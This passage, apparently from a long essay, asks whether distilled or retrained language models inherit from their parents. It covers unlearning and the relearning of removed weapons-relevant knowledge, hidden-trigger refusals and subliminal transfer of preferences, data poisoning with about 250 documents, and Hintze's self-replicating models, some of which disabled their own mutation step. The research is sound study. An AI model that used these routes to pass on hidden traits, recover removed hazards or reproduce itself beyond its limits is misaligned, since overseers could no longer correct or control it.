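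OpenAI's surgery is the same kind of method as that older one, so part of OpenAI Five's trouble may have come from preserving its play too faithfully. A less exact method might have let it improve further. This is a guess, since Mallik and colleagues worked with language models and enlarged each one only once.

Growing a trained model into a larger one also has limits. Mallik and colleagues got the most reliable benefit from doubling a model's size, and beyond a certain ratio training from scratch was just as fast. The benefit was largest when the new model trained on fewer than about 20 tokens per weight, and it faded with longer training. This agrees with Liew and Kato's conclusion that an inherited start matters less the more training follows it.

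Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, designed a reset that tries to restore plasticity at the smallest cost in learned weights. Good random initialisations tend to have weight matrices that treat all directions evenly, without stretching some and squashing others, and long training spoils this evenness. FIRE replaces each trained matrix $W$ with the closest matrix that has it:

$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \|W - \widetilde{W}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde{W}^\top \widetilde{W} = I$$

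The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The condition requires the columns of the new matrix to be at right angles to one another and to have length 1. The whole operation adds less than 1 per cent to training time.

Han and colleagues compared FIRE with a full reset to random weights, and the results depended on the kind of network. Full resets were competitive in image classification and some Atari games, although image accuracy dropped sharply after each reset. In a small language model trained first on Wikipedia and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web text, FIRE did better than continuing to train the existing weights, and a full reset did worse.

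A trained network's layout can be valuable as well. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pruning a trained language model, keeping only some of its connections, gives a pattern of connections that is hard to match by starting again at random. But it also notes a 2019 result in which small networks trained from scratch equalled or beat pruned ones when the pruning removed whole units.

These experiments show that the redesign argument is weaker than OpenAI Five suggested. Training can reduce a network's ability to learn, and starting again from random weights restores it. But partial resets often restore it too, while keeping much of what the network has learned, so a modified copy doesn't have to start from nothing to get past the original's limits.

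### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

The second prediction, about leftovers, has better support. Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The usual approach, called unlearning, is a form of fine-tuning that penalises the model for showing the ability. The model often stops showing it, but a little further training brings it back.

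This is probably because fine-tuning adjusts a model based on its outputs. If a small change somewhere in the network keeps the ability from affecting the outputs, the penalty almost disappears, and so does the pressure to change the weights that hold the ability. Those weights can stay nearly as they were, and a later change can reconnect them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with two small language models of the same design. One was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a randomly initialised student to match the English-only model in the same way.

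The researchers then tried to teach Korean to all three models. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly. The random student learned it about as slowly as the model trained only on English. The result was the same for a second set of models, trained on arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

This is a very clean test of the fresh start, because both students had the same teacher, the same text and nearly the same outputs by the end, and differed only in their starting weights. The old weights held something that no amount of checking the model's ordinary answers would have revealed.

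### Distilling a suppressed model

In practice, nobody has a perfect teacher that never learned the unwanted material, or there would be no need for unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore made imperfect ones. They took models with both wanted and unwanted abilities and suppressed the unwanted ones using three existing methods. GradDiff trains the model to do worse on unwanted material and better on the rest. MaxEnt trains it to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on unwanted material. RMU scrambles the network's internal activity on such material instead of targeting its outputs.

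In arithmetic, MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 per cent to about 1, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 88 per cent to 80. Each suppressed model then became the teacher of a randomly initialised student of the same size, which trained on the same text as the original model for the same number of updates. That text still included Korean or multiplication, but on those passages the student was matching a teacher whose answers were useless.

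To measure what was left, Lee and colleagues trained each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps, which came to about 8 million tokens in the language test and 2 million in arithmetic. An attacker could choose how fast to train, so they tried ten learning rates and recorded the best score that any of them reached at each point. They compared three kinds of model:

| Model | How the developers made it | How it responded to relearning |
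|---|---|---|
| Suppressed only | Fine-tuned to hide the ability | Recovered the ability quickly |
| Suppressed, then distilled | New random weights, trained on the suppressed model's outputs | Recovered it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model |
| Filtered | Trained from scratch without the unwanted material | Slowest; the standard for comparison |

Distillation worked least well in arithmetic when the teacher had been unlearned with RMU. That teacher still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy had fallen to 62 per cent on the problems it was supposed to still be able to solve. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but much less well than the filtered model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well its teacher separates wanted from unwanted abilities.

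Distilling a model into random weights takes about as much compute as training the original, but developers don't have to sort all the training text, as they would with filtering. In these experiments, the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of that text.

### How much of the old model has to go

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it. They distilled the suppressed model into a student with starting weights

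$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random values of the kind used to initialise a network, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove. This is shrink and perturb again, with $1-\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, it starts from ordinary random weights. The researchers call the method UNDO. They tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and trained each damaged student until it had recovered 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the wanted material or had been through the full training text once.

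This experiment varies how much of a fresh start the student gets, to test whether the old ability disappears at some threshold or fades gradually. For Korean, it faded gradually. Removing a fifth of the old weights' values already made a noticeable difference, and resistance rose with further damage, roughly in proportion to the computing needed to repair the student. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only once $\alpha$ reached about 0.55, then kept improving as $\alpha$ rose.

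$\alpha$ is a poor measure of how much of the old structure survives. Halving every weight in a network preserves the pattern among the weights, and the network may work almost as before. Ash and Adams found that one common type of image classifier lost accuracy only when they shrank its weights drastically. The arithmetic model may have kept most of its working structure until $\alpha$ was fairly high, so its late improvement resembles a threshold but doesn't prove that the ability vanished all at once. Neither task showed a point at which a modified copy suddenly began to behave like a new model.

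Damaging the weights mattered more than adding randomness. Varying the strength of the noise made little difference for most values of $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise could also work. A student made that way starts with no random values, only smaller versions of its parent's weights. A defender who equates the fresh start with random initialisation would have to call this student a modified copy, even though it can lose its parent's hidden abilities in much the same way as a rebuilt model.

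Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO, using $\alpha$ = 0.6, with three other methods for making unlearning last. One trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect, another adds noise to its internal activity on unwanted material, and the third distils the model without damaging its weights. Over 500 steps of retraining, models treated with these methods relearned more of the unwanted material than those treated with UNDO. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered text, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

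The method was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly released Google model with about 2 billion weights, from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but it also reduced general ability, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers were limited to distilling on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the amount in Gemma's original training. The scores below are for a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

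| Share of old weights' values removed ($\alpha$) | Score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

In the small models, by comparison, a student with $\alpha$ at 0.6 recovered after training on about 35 per cent of the original text for language and about 20 per cent for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the full training text and enough computing power could do the same for a large model, but they have not shown it.

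### Starting weights, filtering and computing

Three things could explain why a rebuilt model does better than a modified one. It no longer has the old weights, it may learn from a more carefully chosen source, and it often gets more training. The experiments separate these explanations fairly well for leftovers from the old model, but less well for redesign.

Losing the old weights explains the difference between the two students of the English-only teacher, since their distillation was otherwise the same. It also explains some of the recovered plasticity, though FIRE and shrink-and-perturb show that developers can often restore plasticity without random initialisation. Removing hidden abilities also depends on breaking up the old structure, which random initialisation does most thoroughly.

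Starting from random weights removes wanted and unwanted abilities alike, and which ones return depends on what was filtered out of the teacher. A student that started from random weights and learned from the original bilingual model would be expected to learn Korean along with English. The actual student didn't learn Korean because the researchers had suppressed it in the teacher first. The RMU student was disappointing because its teacher had been poorly filtered.

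Restoring the wanted abilities takes computing. In the Gemma experiment, a damaged student learned from a filtered teacher but didn't get enough training to repair the damage, so it lost useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Extra training can't fully explain Rerun's result, because Rerun used only a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five. But Rerun combined a random start with better settings and a kind of filtering, since it never trained on the obsolete versions of the game, and no experiment has measured how much each contributed.

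The defender's case is therefore stronger on leftovers than on redesign, though a rebuilt model is free only of what its developers keep out of its training. Behaviour deliberately planted in a teacher can survive distillation if the teacher's outputs convey it. As a rule, a student learns only what those outputs appear to contain, but in one known exception, hidden traits can pass between models that share the same initialisation.

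## What a retrained model inherits, and from whom

A model retrained from random weights is another model's offspring only if it inherits something particular to that parent. A student model that performs a task as well as its teacher may have picked up the teacher's way of doing it, or may just have learned the task. Telling these apart requires a measure of heredity.

### Measuring heredity

The usual measure of how far offspring take after their own parents is the slope of a line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's:

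$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{parent},\ \text{offspring})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{parent})}$$

The covariance is positive if parents with above-average values tend to have offspring with above-average values. Dividing it by the variance among parents gives the average rise in the offspring's trait per unit rise in the parent's. Suppose four teacher models train one student each, and we count how often each model writes "however" per 10,000 words.

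| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 2 | 5 |
| Pair B | 4 | 5 |
| Pair C | 6 | 6 |
| Pair D | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |

Multiplying each teacher's distance from the mean by its student's distance and adding the products gives 3 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 10. The teachers' squared distances add up to 20, so $b$ is 10/20 = 0.5, and half of any difference between teachers reaches their students. If developers keep only teachers C and D, which average 2 above the mean for all teachers, the students of those two average 7, which is 1 above the mean for all students.

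If all four students had scored 8, they would all have matched teacher D, but $b$ would be zero, because the teachers' scores would not help predict the students'. Uniformly high scores are therefore not evidence of heredity. The slope also doesn't identify the cause of a resemblance. If each teacher and student shared a training set that the other pairs lacked, the resemblance could come from the data. A good experiment gives every student the same data and changes only the teacher.

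### Agreement and shared mistakes

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained student image classifiers to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a student could in principle match its teacher perfectly. With a small network and handwritten digits, the student gave the teacher's answer on more than 99 per cent of new images. With a larger network and photographs in a hundred categories, agreement stayed below 80 per cent however many extra images the researchers supplied. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which was possible only because they did not match them exactly.

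Even the agreement that remained came mostly from student and teacher both classifying most photographs correctly, not from inheritance. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on the outputs of an unrelated teacher, and those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The researchers then gave students starting weights that mixed the teacher's finished weights with random ones. Students that started with a quarter of the teacher's values or less settled into a different solution and kept disagreeing with the teacher, even about the training images. At 37.5 per cent, agreement on those images jumped to nearly 100 per cent, and above that threshold training led students back to the teacher's solution. This result comes from one small image network, but it is the clearest sign yet of a natural line between a modified copy and a new model. Lee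 and colleagues found no such jump for Korean when they gradually damaged language models.

More recent work also shows that students are imperfect copies. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100 per cent, although on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, in language models, distillation brought students' reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the closest students were not reliably the best.

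Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared successes, which is why an examiner who suspects copying looks at the wrong answers. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) counted the mistakes that their models shared. Jets are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and the models distinguish jets produced by a top quark from an unwanted background of other jets. The researchers distilled six teacher models into small student models of five designs, and trained the same five designs on the same jets without a teacher.

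In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the student trained without a teacher did. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to wrongly accept it if its own teacher had. This is heredity in the strict sense, but the effect is small. The strongest teacher wrongly accepted roughly 310 of the 200,000 background jets in the test. One student design accepted 211 of those jets without a teacher and 235 after distillation. So only about one in ten of the shared mistakes can be attributed to the teacher, and the rest probably involved jets that are hard for any model to classify.

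The teacher's successes had a larger effect. Among the jets that this teacher correctly rejected, the student's mistakes fell from 303 to 100. Students of two quite different designs also made almost the same predictions, because both followed the same teacher. Distillation brought the smallest student, with about 1,200 weights, no closer to its teacher, so a student can be too small to inherit anything.

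### Style and hidden preferences

Writing style passes on more clearly. Jang, Kim and colleagues replaced the words of each answer with grammatical labels such as noun and verb, then looked for runs of three to five labels that distinguish one possible teacher from the others (*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, 2026). In a controlled test, they identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, they never identified a wrong one.

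They also examined twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten of the twelve were made without any more text from R1. The method traced all twelve to R1, and correctly found no trace of R1 in the two Qwen models that the students had started from. It worked much less well when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher.

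The Qwen models distilled from R1 got their starting weights from Qwen and part of their style from R1. Under the bottleneck criterion they are modified Qwen models, though someone who judged only by their prose would group them with R1.

Other properties pass on unevenly:

- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while students that matched the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more.
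- A coding agent distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its teacher's whole repertoire of actions but used it more predictably, according to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026).
- *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which students stayed accurate but lost the teacher's structured way of reasoning.
- Fairness and social bias can change during distillation without affecting the usual scores, as *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out.

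In subliminal learning, a model inherits a preference from data that doesn't mention it. Researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as one for bears, and have it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists often comes to prefer bears too. The usual explanation is that both models started from the same random weights, so a slight statistical quirk in the numbers corresponds to the same preference in each. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this shared initialisation is required.

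In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement with families of small language models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Their controls were students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column covers only the runs in which the student beat every control.

| How teacher and student differ | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the probability of the favoured animal |
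|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Hidden inheritance therefore does not strictly require shared initialisation, but the effect is small without it. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already pre-trained, so none of their students made a fresh start. A student rebuilt from new random weights would probably still lose most of its hidden inheritance, unless its developers reused the teacher's starting values. Visible inheritance may not depend on those values. Stanton and colleagues trained some image classifiers from the same initial random weights as their teacher. These students' agreement with the teacher was 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for students that started from different random weights.

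### Whether inherited data make a parent

The obvious candidate for a distilled student's parent is its teacher model. Whether a model trained from scratch on inherited data has an obvious candidate depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the earlier model contributed | Is it a parent? |
|---|---|---|
| A public corpus that no model wrote | Nothing | No |
| A corpus that the earlier model filtered | A choice among texts by others | At most weakly |
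| The earlier model's own outputs | The text itself | Yes, as a formal parent |

Suppose a company trains a model on a collection of old books, and two years later trains another from random weights on the same books. The two models may be very alike, and if several companies did this, each with its own collection, the slope $b$ between earlier and later models could be well above zero. But if a company had never built its earlier model, the later one would have turned out the same. Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction requires specific earlier individuals to do most of the producing, and here the earlier model played no part in producing the later one. The later model is therefore a new individual without a parent, and it resembles the earlier one because both were trained on the same books.

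Anyone who defends the bottleneck criterion therefore has to say that many models trained from scratch are not offspring, including some that their developers call successors.

Filtering is harder to judge. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model with a particular preference scores existing examples, and the researchers keep the ones that fit the preference best. Tang and colleagues report that preferences passed this way even to students from other model families. The filtering model therefore causes a specific resemblance. A plant breeder who keeps only red tulips does too, and we don't consider the breeder their parent, though the comparison is imperfect because the filter and the student are both language models. The word "most" in the definition counts against the filter, since picking one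 document out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, and the document's author supplied everything in it. The case for counting a filter as a parent is stronger if it is very selective than if it only removes spam.

The case for counting a source of training data as a parent is strongest when the data is an earlier model's outputs. Training on them amounts to distillation through text, which makes the earlier model a formal parent, like a retrovirus. The case weakens as the number of authors grows. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites evidence that machines translated much of the public web, and that in some documented projects models wrote over 98 per cent of the data for the later, behaviour-shaping stages of training. A corpus scraped from the web today may contain text from thousands of unidentified models. Together they influence the next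 model, but no single one of them is mainly responsible for producing it.

Someone who wants every model to have a parent could choose the dataset, even though a dataset isn't the same kind of thing as a model. Godfrey-Smith uses cases like ferns to argue that parent and offspring need not be alike, provided the form comes back later in the cycle. A leafy fern releases spores, and a spore grows into a small, flat, heart-shaped plant that lives independently and produces the eggs and sperm from which the next leafy fern grows. A model that writes a corpus, which trains a model, which writes another corpus, fits this pattern well. A dataset of old books doesn't fit it, because no model produced the books.

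The training recipe is another candidate for the parent. Dalla Riva's framework already lets a descendant inherit a recipe, and recipes are copied, altered and copied again, so they may well form lineages. But a parent is a particular thing, whereas a recipe is a type, like a genotype or the text of a cookbook. If two companies follow the same published recipe without knowing of each other, it is hard to see which particular thing would be the parent.

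The laboratory is at least a particular thing, and it does most of the work of making the new model, but it is the wrong kind of thing to be a parent, just as a beaver isn't the parent of its dam. This argument could also seem to deny parents to fine-tuned copies, since people do the work of fine-tuning too. But an infected cell does the work of making a new retrovirus, and the old virus still counts as the parent because it supplies the form. By that standard, fine-tuned copies and distilled students have parents, and the second model trained on old books has none.

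### Losing variety over generations

If models do have offspring through their outputs, small losses can add up over generations. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which happens when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. Rare abilities vanish first, and the lineage drifts towards its most common behaviour. In their study, keeping 10 per cent of the original data in each round left only minor damage. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, even though real data made up only a tenth of the pool after ten generations.

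Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, explains both results with population genetics. The simplest version treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts, skills or turns of phrase, each with a probability. To make a child model, one draws a sample of $n$ items from the parent and sets each item's probability in the child to its frequency in the sample. If the parent produces "rug" 3 per cent of the time and the word happens to make up 2 per cent of the sample, the child will produce it 2 per cent of the time.

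This is the same arithmetic as the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of evolution without selection, in which each generation's genes are a random sample of the previous generation's. The population here is the set of training samples, so drift can occur with only one parent AI model and one child.

Gilestro measures variety by the chance that two random draws from a model are different items:

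$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of item $i$. To see how $H$ changes, draw two items from the child. With probability $1/n$, both go back to the same training sample, so they must be identical. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability $H$. On average, then, each generation keeps a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the variety, and after $t$ generations

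$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 200 samples per generation, a model that starts with two equally likely items has an $H$ of 0.5. The expected value falls to 0.4975 after one generation and to about 0.30 after 100. With a million samples per generation, it would take almost 700,000 generations to halve the variety.

Rare items are much more likely to be lost. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of being absent from 200 samples. The child then gives it a probability of zero, and so will every later generation, because nothing in the lineage can bring it back. A large $n$ makes the loss of common items very unlikely, but some items will always be rare enough to disappear.

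The single-celled spore of Dawkins's seaweed carries the parent's whole genome, whereas a training corpus carries only what the parent model happened to produce. A model retrained from random weights therefore has to learn everything again from that sample. An exact copy of a weight file keeps what the parent learned. Fine-tuning may damage some of that knowledge, but it doesn't force the model to relearn everything.

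### Why the number of real samples matters

Now suppose each generation also trains on $m$ samples of real data. Gilestro compares these samples to immigrants from a large outside population that never changes. They bring back lost items, and variety settles at a steady level.

A short calculation gives that level when real samples are a small minority. Drift removes about $H/n$ of the variety in each generation. In a random pair of the child's items, the chance that one of them came from the real data is about $2m/n$, and such a pair differs about as often as a pair of real items, with probability $H^*$. The gain is therefore about $(2m/n)(H^* - H)$. Setting loss equal to gain cancels $n$:

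$$\frac{H}{n} = \frac{2m}{n}(H^* - H) \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \approx H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

A larger training set dilutes the real samples, but it slows drift by the same factor. These effects cancel, so the result depends on the number of real samples, whatever their share of the set. The figures below come from Gilestro's exact formula, which the simulations matched to within 0.5 per cent.

| Samples from the parent | Real samples | Real share | Variety kept |
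|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 0.00005% | 67% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.8% | 95% |
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.0005% | 95% |

Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one. The result also helps explain Gerstgrasser's experiment, in which the amount of real data stayed the same while its share of the total fell.

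However, ten real samples would do little to protect any particular rare skill. If a skill appears in one real example out of 10,000, even 10,000 real samples per generation have only a 63 per cent chance of including it. The choice of samples matters too. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of choosing the same number of real samples. Samples aimed at one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while samples spread over all ten kept 7 per cent.

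### Trained networks and language models

Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so Gilestro repeated the procedure with trained ones. The first network learned to draw the ten handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, making thirty varieties. A fresh copy then trained only on the first network's drawings, and so on for fifteen generations, by which point the lineage drew a single blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, the lineage kept all thirty varieties.

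This network collapsed faster than drift alone predicts, because it exaggerated whatever was already common. Networks that generate sequences had the opposite bias, giving some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly but also kept producing spurious items. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable term to the simple model. Real data reduced collapse in every network, but these experiments varied the share of real data, so they don't test whether the number of real examples is what matters. For that, Gilestro relies on the formula and on studies by others, including one in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in language models of very different sizes.

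A child model can also learn from several parents at once. Suppose that one of four parents knows a rare fact and the child trains on their averaged outputs. The fact is four times as likely to be in the mixture as in the outputs of one parent chosen at random, but when it is there, it appears a quarter as often. For very rare facts the two effects cancel, so the extra parents don't help. Gilestro compares this to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare advantage would be halved at every cross and soon disappear.

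The language-model experiments concern merging and fine-tuning rather than drift. Gilestro trained three adapters on different kinds of puzzle and merged them into one model, which scored 65 per cent overall, against 59 for its best parent. Merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, such as when one answered "yes" or "no" and another answered "1" or "2". Training the parents for longer on unrelated tasks did no harm.

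In another experiment, three lineages of a model with 1.5 billion weights learned six skills over six generations. Each child started from its parent's adapter and also trained on 150 real examples of older skills. Lineages that never merged finished with an average accuracy of 80 per cent, and their accuracy on the first skill did not decline. Lineages that merged with a contemporary in every generation fell to 27 per cent. The lineages that did well were chains of modified copies with no fresh start. Gilestro did not run the matching experiment, in which each language model starts from random weights and learns from the previous model's text.

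## An experiment comparing ways for a language model to reproduce

*Self-Replicating Language Models* comes closest to directly comparing rebuilt and modified lineages. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life, wanted to know whether a language model could reproduce in a way that lets it evolve by natural selection. Hintze lists five ways for a model to reproduce, which are classified below using the bottleneck criterion.

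| How the model reproduces | Does little pass? | Is there a fresh start? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file exactly | No | No | Copies well but produces no new variation |
| Rebuilding from a text genome | Yes, a few thousand bytes | Yes | Improved under selection |
| Copying the weights with random changes | No | No | Died out, stopped mutating or stalled |
| Teaching a randomly initialised student | Depends on the measure | Yes | Passed on part of the parent's knowledge |
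| Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy | No | No | Not tested |

The only method that clearly meets both conditions also adapted best. The experiments differed in several other ways that could explain this result, so it is weaker support for the bottleneck than it first appears.

### Rebuilding from a text genome

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't write them out for a child model. Hintze took a solution from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. Von Neumann's machine carries a description of itself. It follows the description to build its offspring, and it also copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. Without that copy, the offspring would work but could not reproduce.

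In Hintze's version, the description is a short program, which the paper calls a genome. Running the program trains a new network from random weights to write out that program's text. An outside system, called the box, runs each genome and collects each model's output. It treats every genome alike and keeps models from reading one another's files, so a child can inherit only what is in the text.

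*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objected that an earlier kind of self-copying network was not truly self-replicating, because it depended on outside machinery for copying and training. Hintze's models also depend on outside machinery for both. Hintze replies that no organism makes everything it needs, and that viruses evolve even though their hosts do most of the work of reproducing them.

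The first genome that Hintze tested is 1,791 bytes long and trains a model with 1,185,409 weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each parent. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. The others had mutations, which occurred when the model picked a wrong character during sampling. All of these mutations were fatal, because almost any change breaks a program.

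To test whether offspring would inherit a harmless mutation, Hintze added about a thousand bytes of comments that the program ignores. In one mutant that still worked, the word "ever" had become "evs.". All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The genome therefore provides heredity as well as variation.

### Selection for better copying

For the next experiment, Hintze used a different genome and deliberately made it copy itself poorly, so that selection could improve it. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its settings, such as the width of the network, were sums of several small numbers, so a mutation that knocked out one number changed a setting slightly and left the program working.

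One hundred models each received the same computing budget, $B$. A model spent $C$ of it on its own training and $R$ on each offspring, so a working model had

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 40 trillion operations, the founding model used 15.6 trillion on training and had 24 offspring at 1 trillion each. The box then drew the next hundred at random from everyone's offspring. It gave the models no score, so a model could spread only by copying itself more accurately or more cheaply.

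The population almost died out at first, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, the rate of exact copying had risen from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations account for the rise. The founder made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts. After a mutation that widened the network slightly, a descendant made 12 in 21. After a second mutation, which sped up learning, a later descendant made 21 in 25. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from the founder through both mutations.

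An earlier trial failed because Hintze selected parents by how little training they used, without checking how many viable offspring they produced. In generation 17, a mutant that had barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

### A lineage that lost a component

Populations were too expensive to run for hundreds of generations, so Hintze also followed three single lineages, each with its own genome. At every step a few children competed, and the best one replaced the parent even if it was worse. Two of the lineages carried extra text that had no effect on their success, a short story in one and 100 facts in the other. Their fitness was

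$$F = \frac{A^2}{C}$$

where $A$ is the share of a model's offspring that work and $C$ is the average cost of making a copy. Halving the cost doubles fitness, while halving the share of working offspring cuts it to a quarter.

In the lineage with the story, the resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. During that decline, the lineage lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. A model that only has to recite one text can work without this layer by learning which character belongs in each position.

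This is the best evidence in the study for Dawkins's redesign argument. Each child grew its network afresh, so a change to the program's text could remove a whole component without leaving a damaged network. When the weights themselves pass to the child, the same change is fatal, because the inherited weights no longer fit the network the program describes. OpenAI's engineers did change a trained network's architecture, but only through carefully planned operations. However, Hintze's lineage lost a part it didn't need, so the experiment doesn't show that rebuilding helps a lineage gain a complicated new one.

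The lineage with the facts had the same bottleneck and fresh start but acquired no beneficial mutation. Over 300 steps, errors appeared in 26 of its 100 facts, though it could still answer 84 of the questions. The story in the other lineage shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and drifted from its original meaning. Parts of the text that didn't affect fitness decayed, as population genetics predicts.

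### The controller

The third lineage had to learn a simple game in which blocks fall one at a time and the player has to catch small ones and avoid large ones. The player has a blind spot, so it can't tell the sizes apart at a glance and must remember what it has seen. The controller, a row of 64 letters in the genome, determines the player's response to each combination of what it sees and remembers. A random controller handles about 47 per cent of the blocks correctly, and the best controller without memory handles 77.5 per cent.

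Hintze designed this genome so that its model's predictions would be uncertain for the controller's letters but certain for almost everything else. Each child differed from its parent in about 4 of the controller's 64 letters, and on average 16 of a model's 20 children matched it everywhere else. Hintze compares this to disease-causing bacteria in which certain stretches of DNA mutate unusually often. The most successful of the bacterial mats in the experiment by Hammerschmidt and colleagues had evolved such a stretch.

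At each step, Hintze scored the controllers of 20 children and continued with the best-scoring child that could reproduce. The lineage beat the best memoryless controller within 8 steps and had a perfect controller at step 107. Meanwhile, the genome's own machinery drifted, because Hintze ranked the children only by game score. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and by step 97 the lineage could no longer introduce three of the twelve possible letters into its controller.

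### Weights as the genome

Hintze then reversed the arrangement. A child inherited its parent's weights, with random changes to a few of them, and was not trained. The model still wrote a program, but the program now copied and mutated the weights. The child didn't inherit this program and had to write its own using its weights.

The text also contained a controller for the same game. The founding model had 10,761 weights and handled 40 of the 80 test blocks correctly. A model whose program worked had fitness $1.2^c$, where $c$ was the number of blocks it handled correctly, so each additional correct block increased its expected offspring by 20 per cent. A model with a broken program had a fitness of zero.

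Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, which comes to about one changed weight per child. At the lowest rate, only about one child in thirty had any change at all. The populations had three kinds of outcome:

- **Meltdown.** Harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Most populations at the highest mutation rate died out.
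- **Freezing.** In twelve populations at that rate, the models came to write a program in which the mutating step no longer ran. Their children were perfect copies, so none of them had a fatal mutation, and these models took over.
- **Stalling.** Working models improved from 50 per cent to an average of only 57 to 60, well below what a controller without memory can reach.

Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that trial died out.

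The same random changes affected both the copying program and the controller. The program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so most changes that altered the text damaged the program. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes a milder version of this conflict in an earlier network that output its own weights and also had to solve a second task. As the network improved at one, it got worse at the other.

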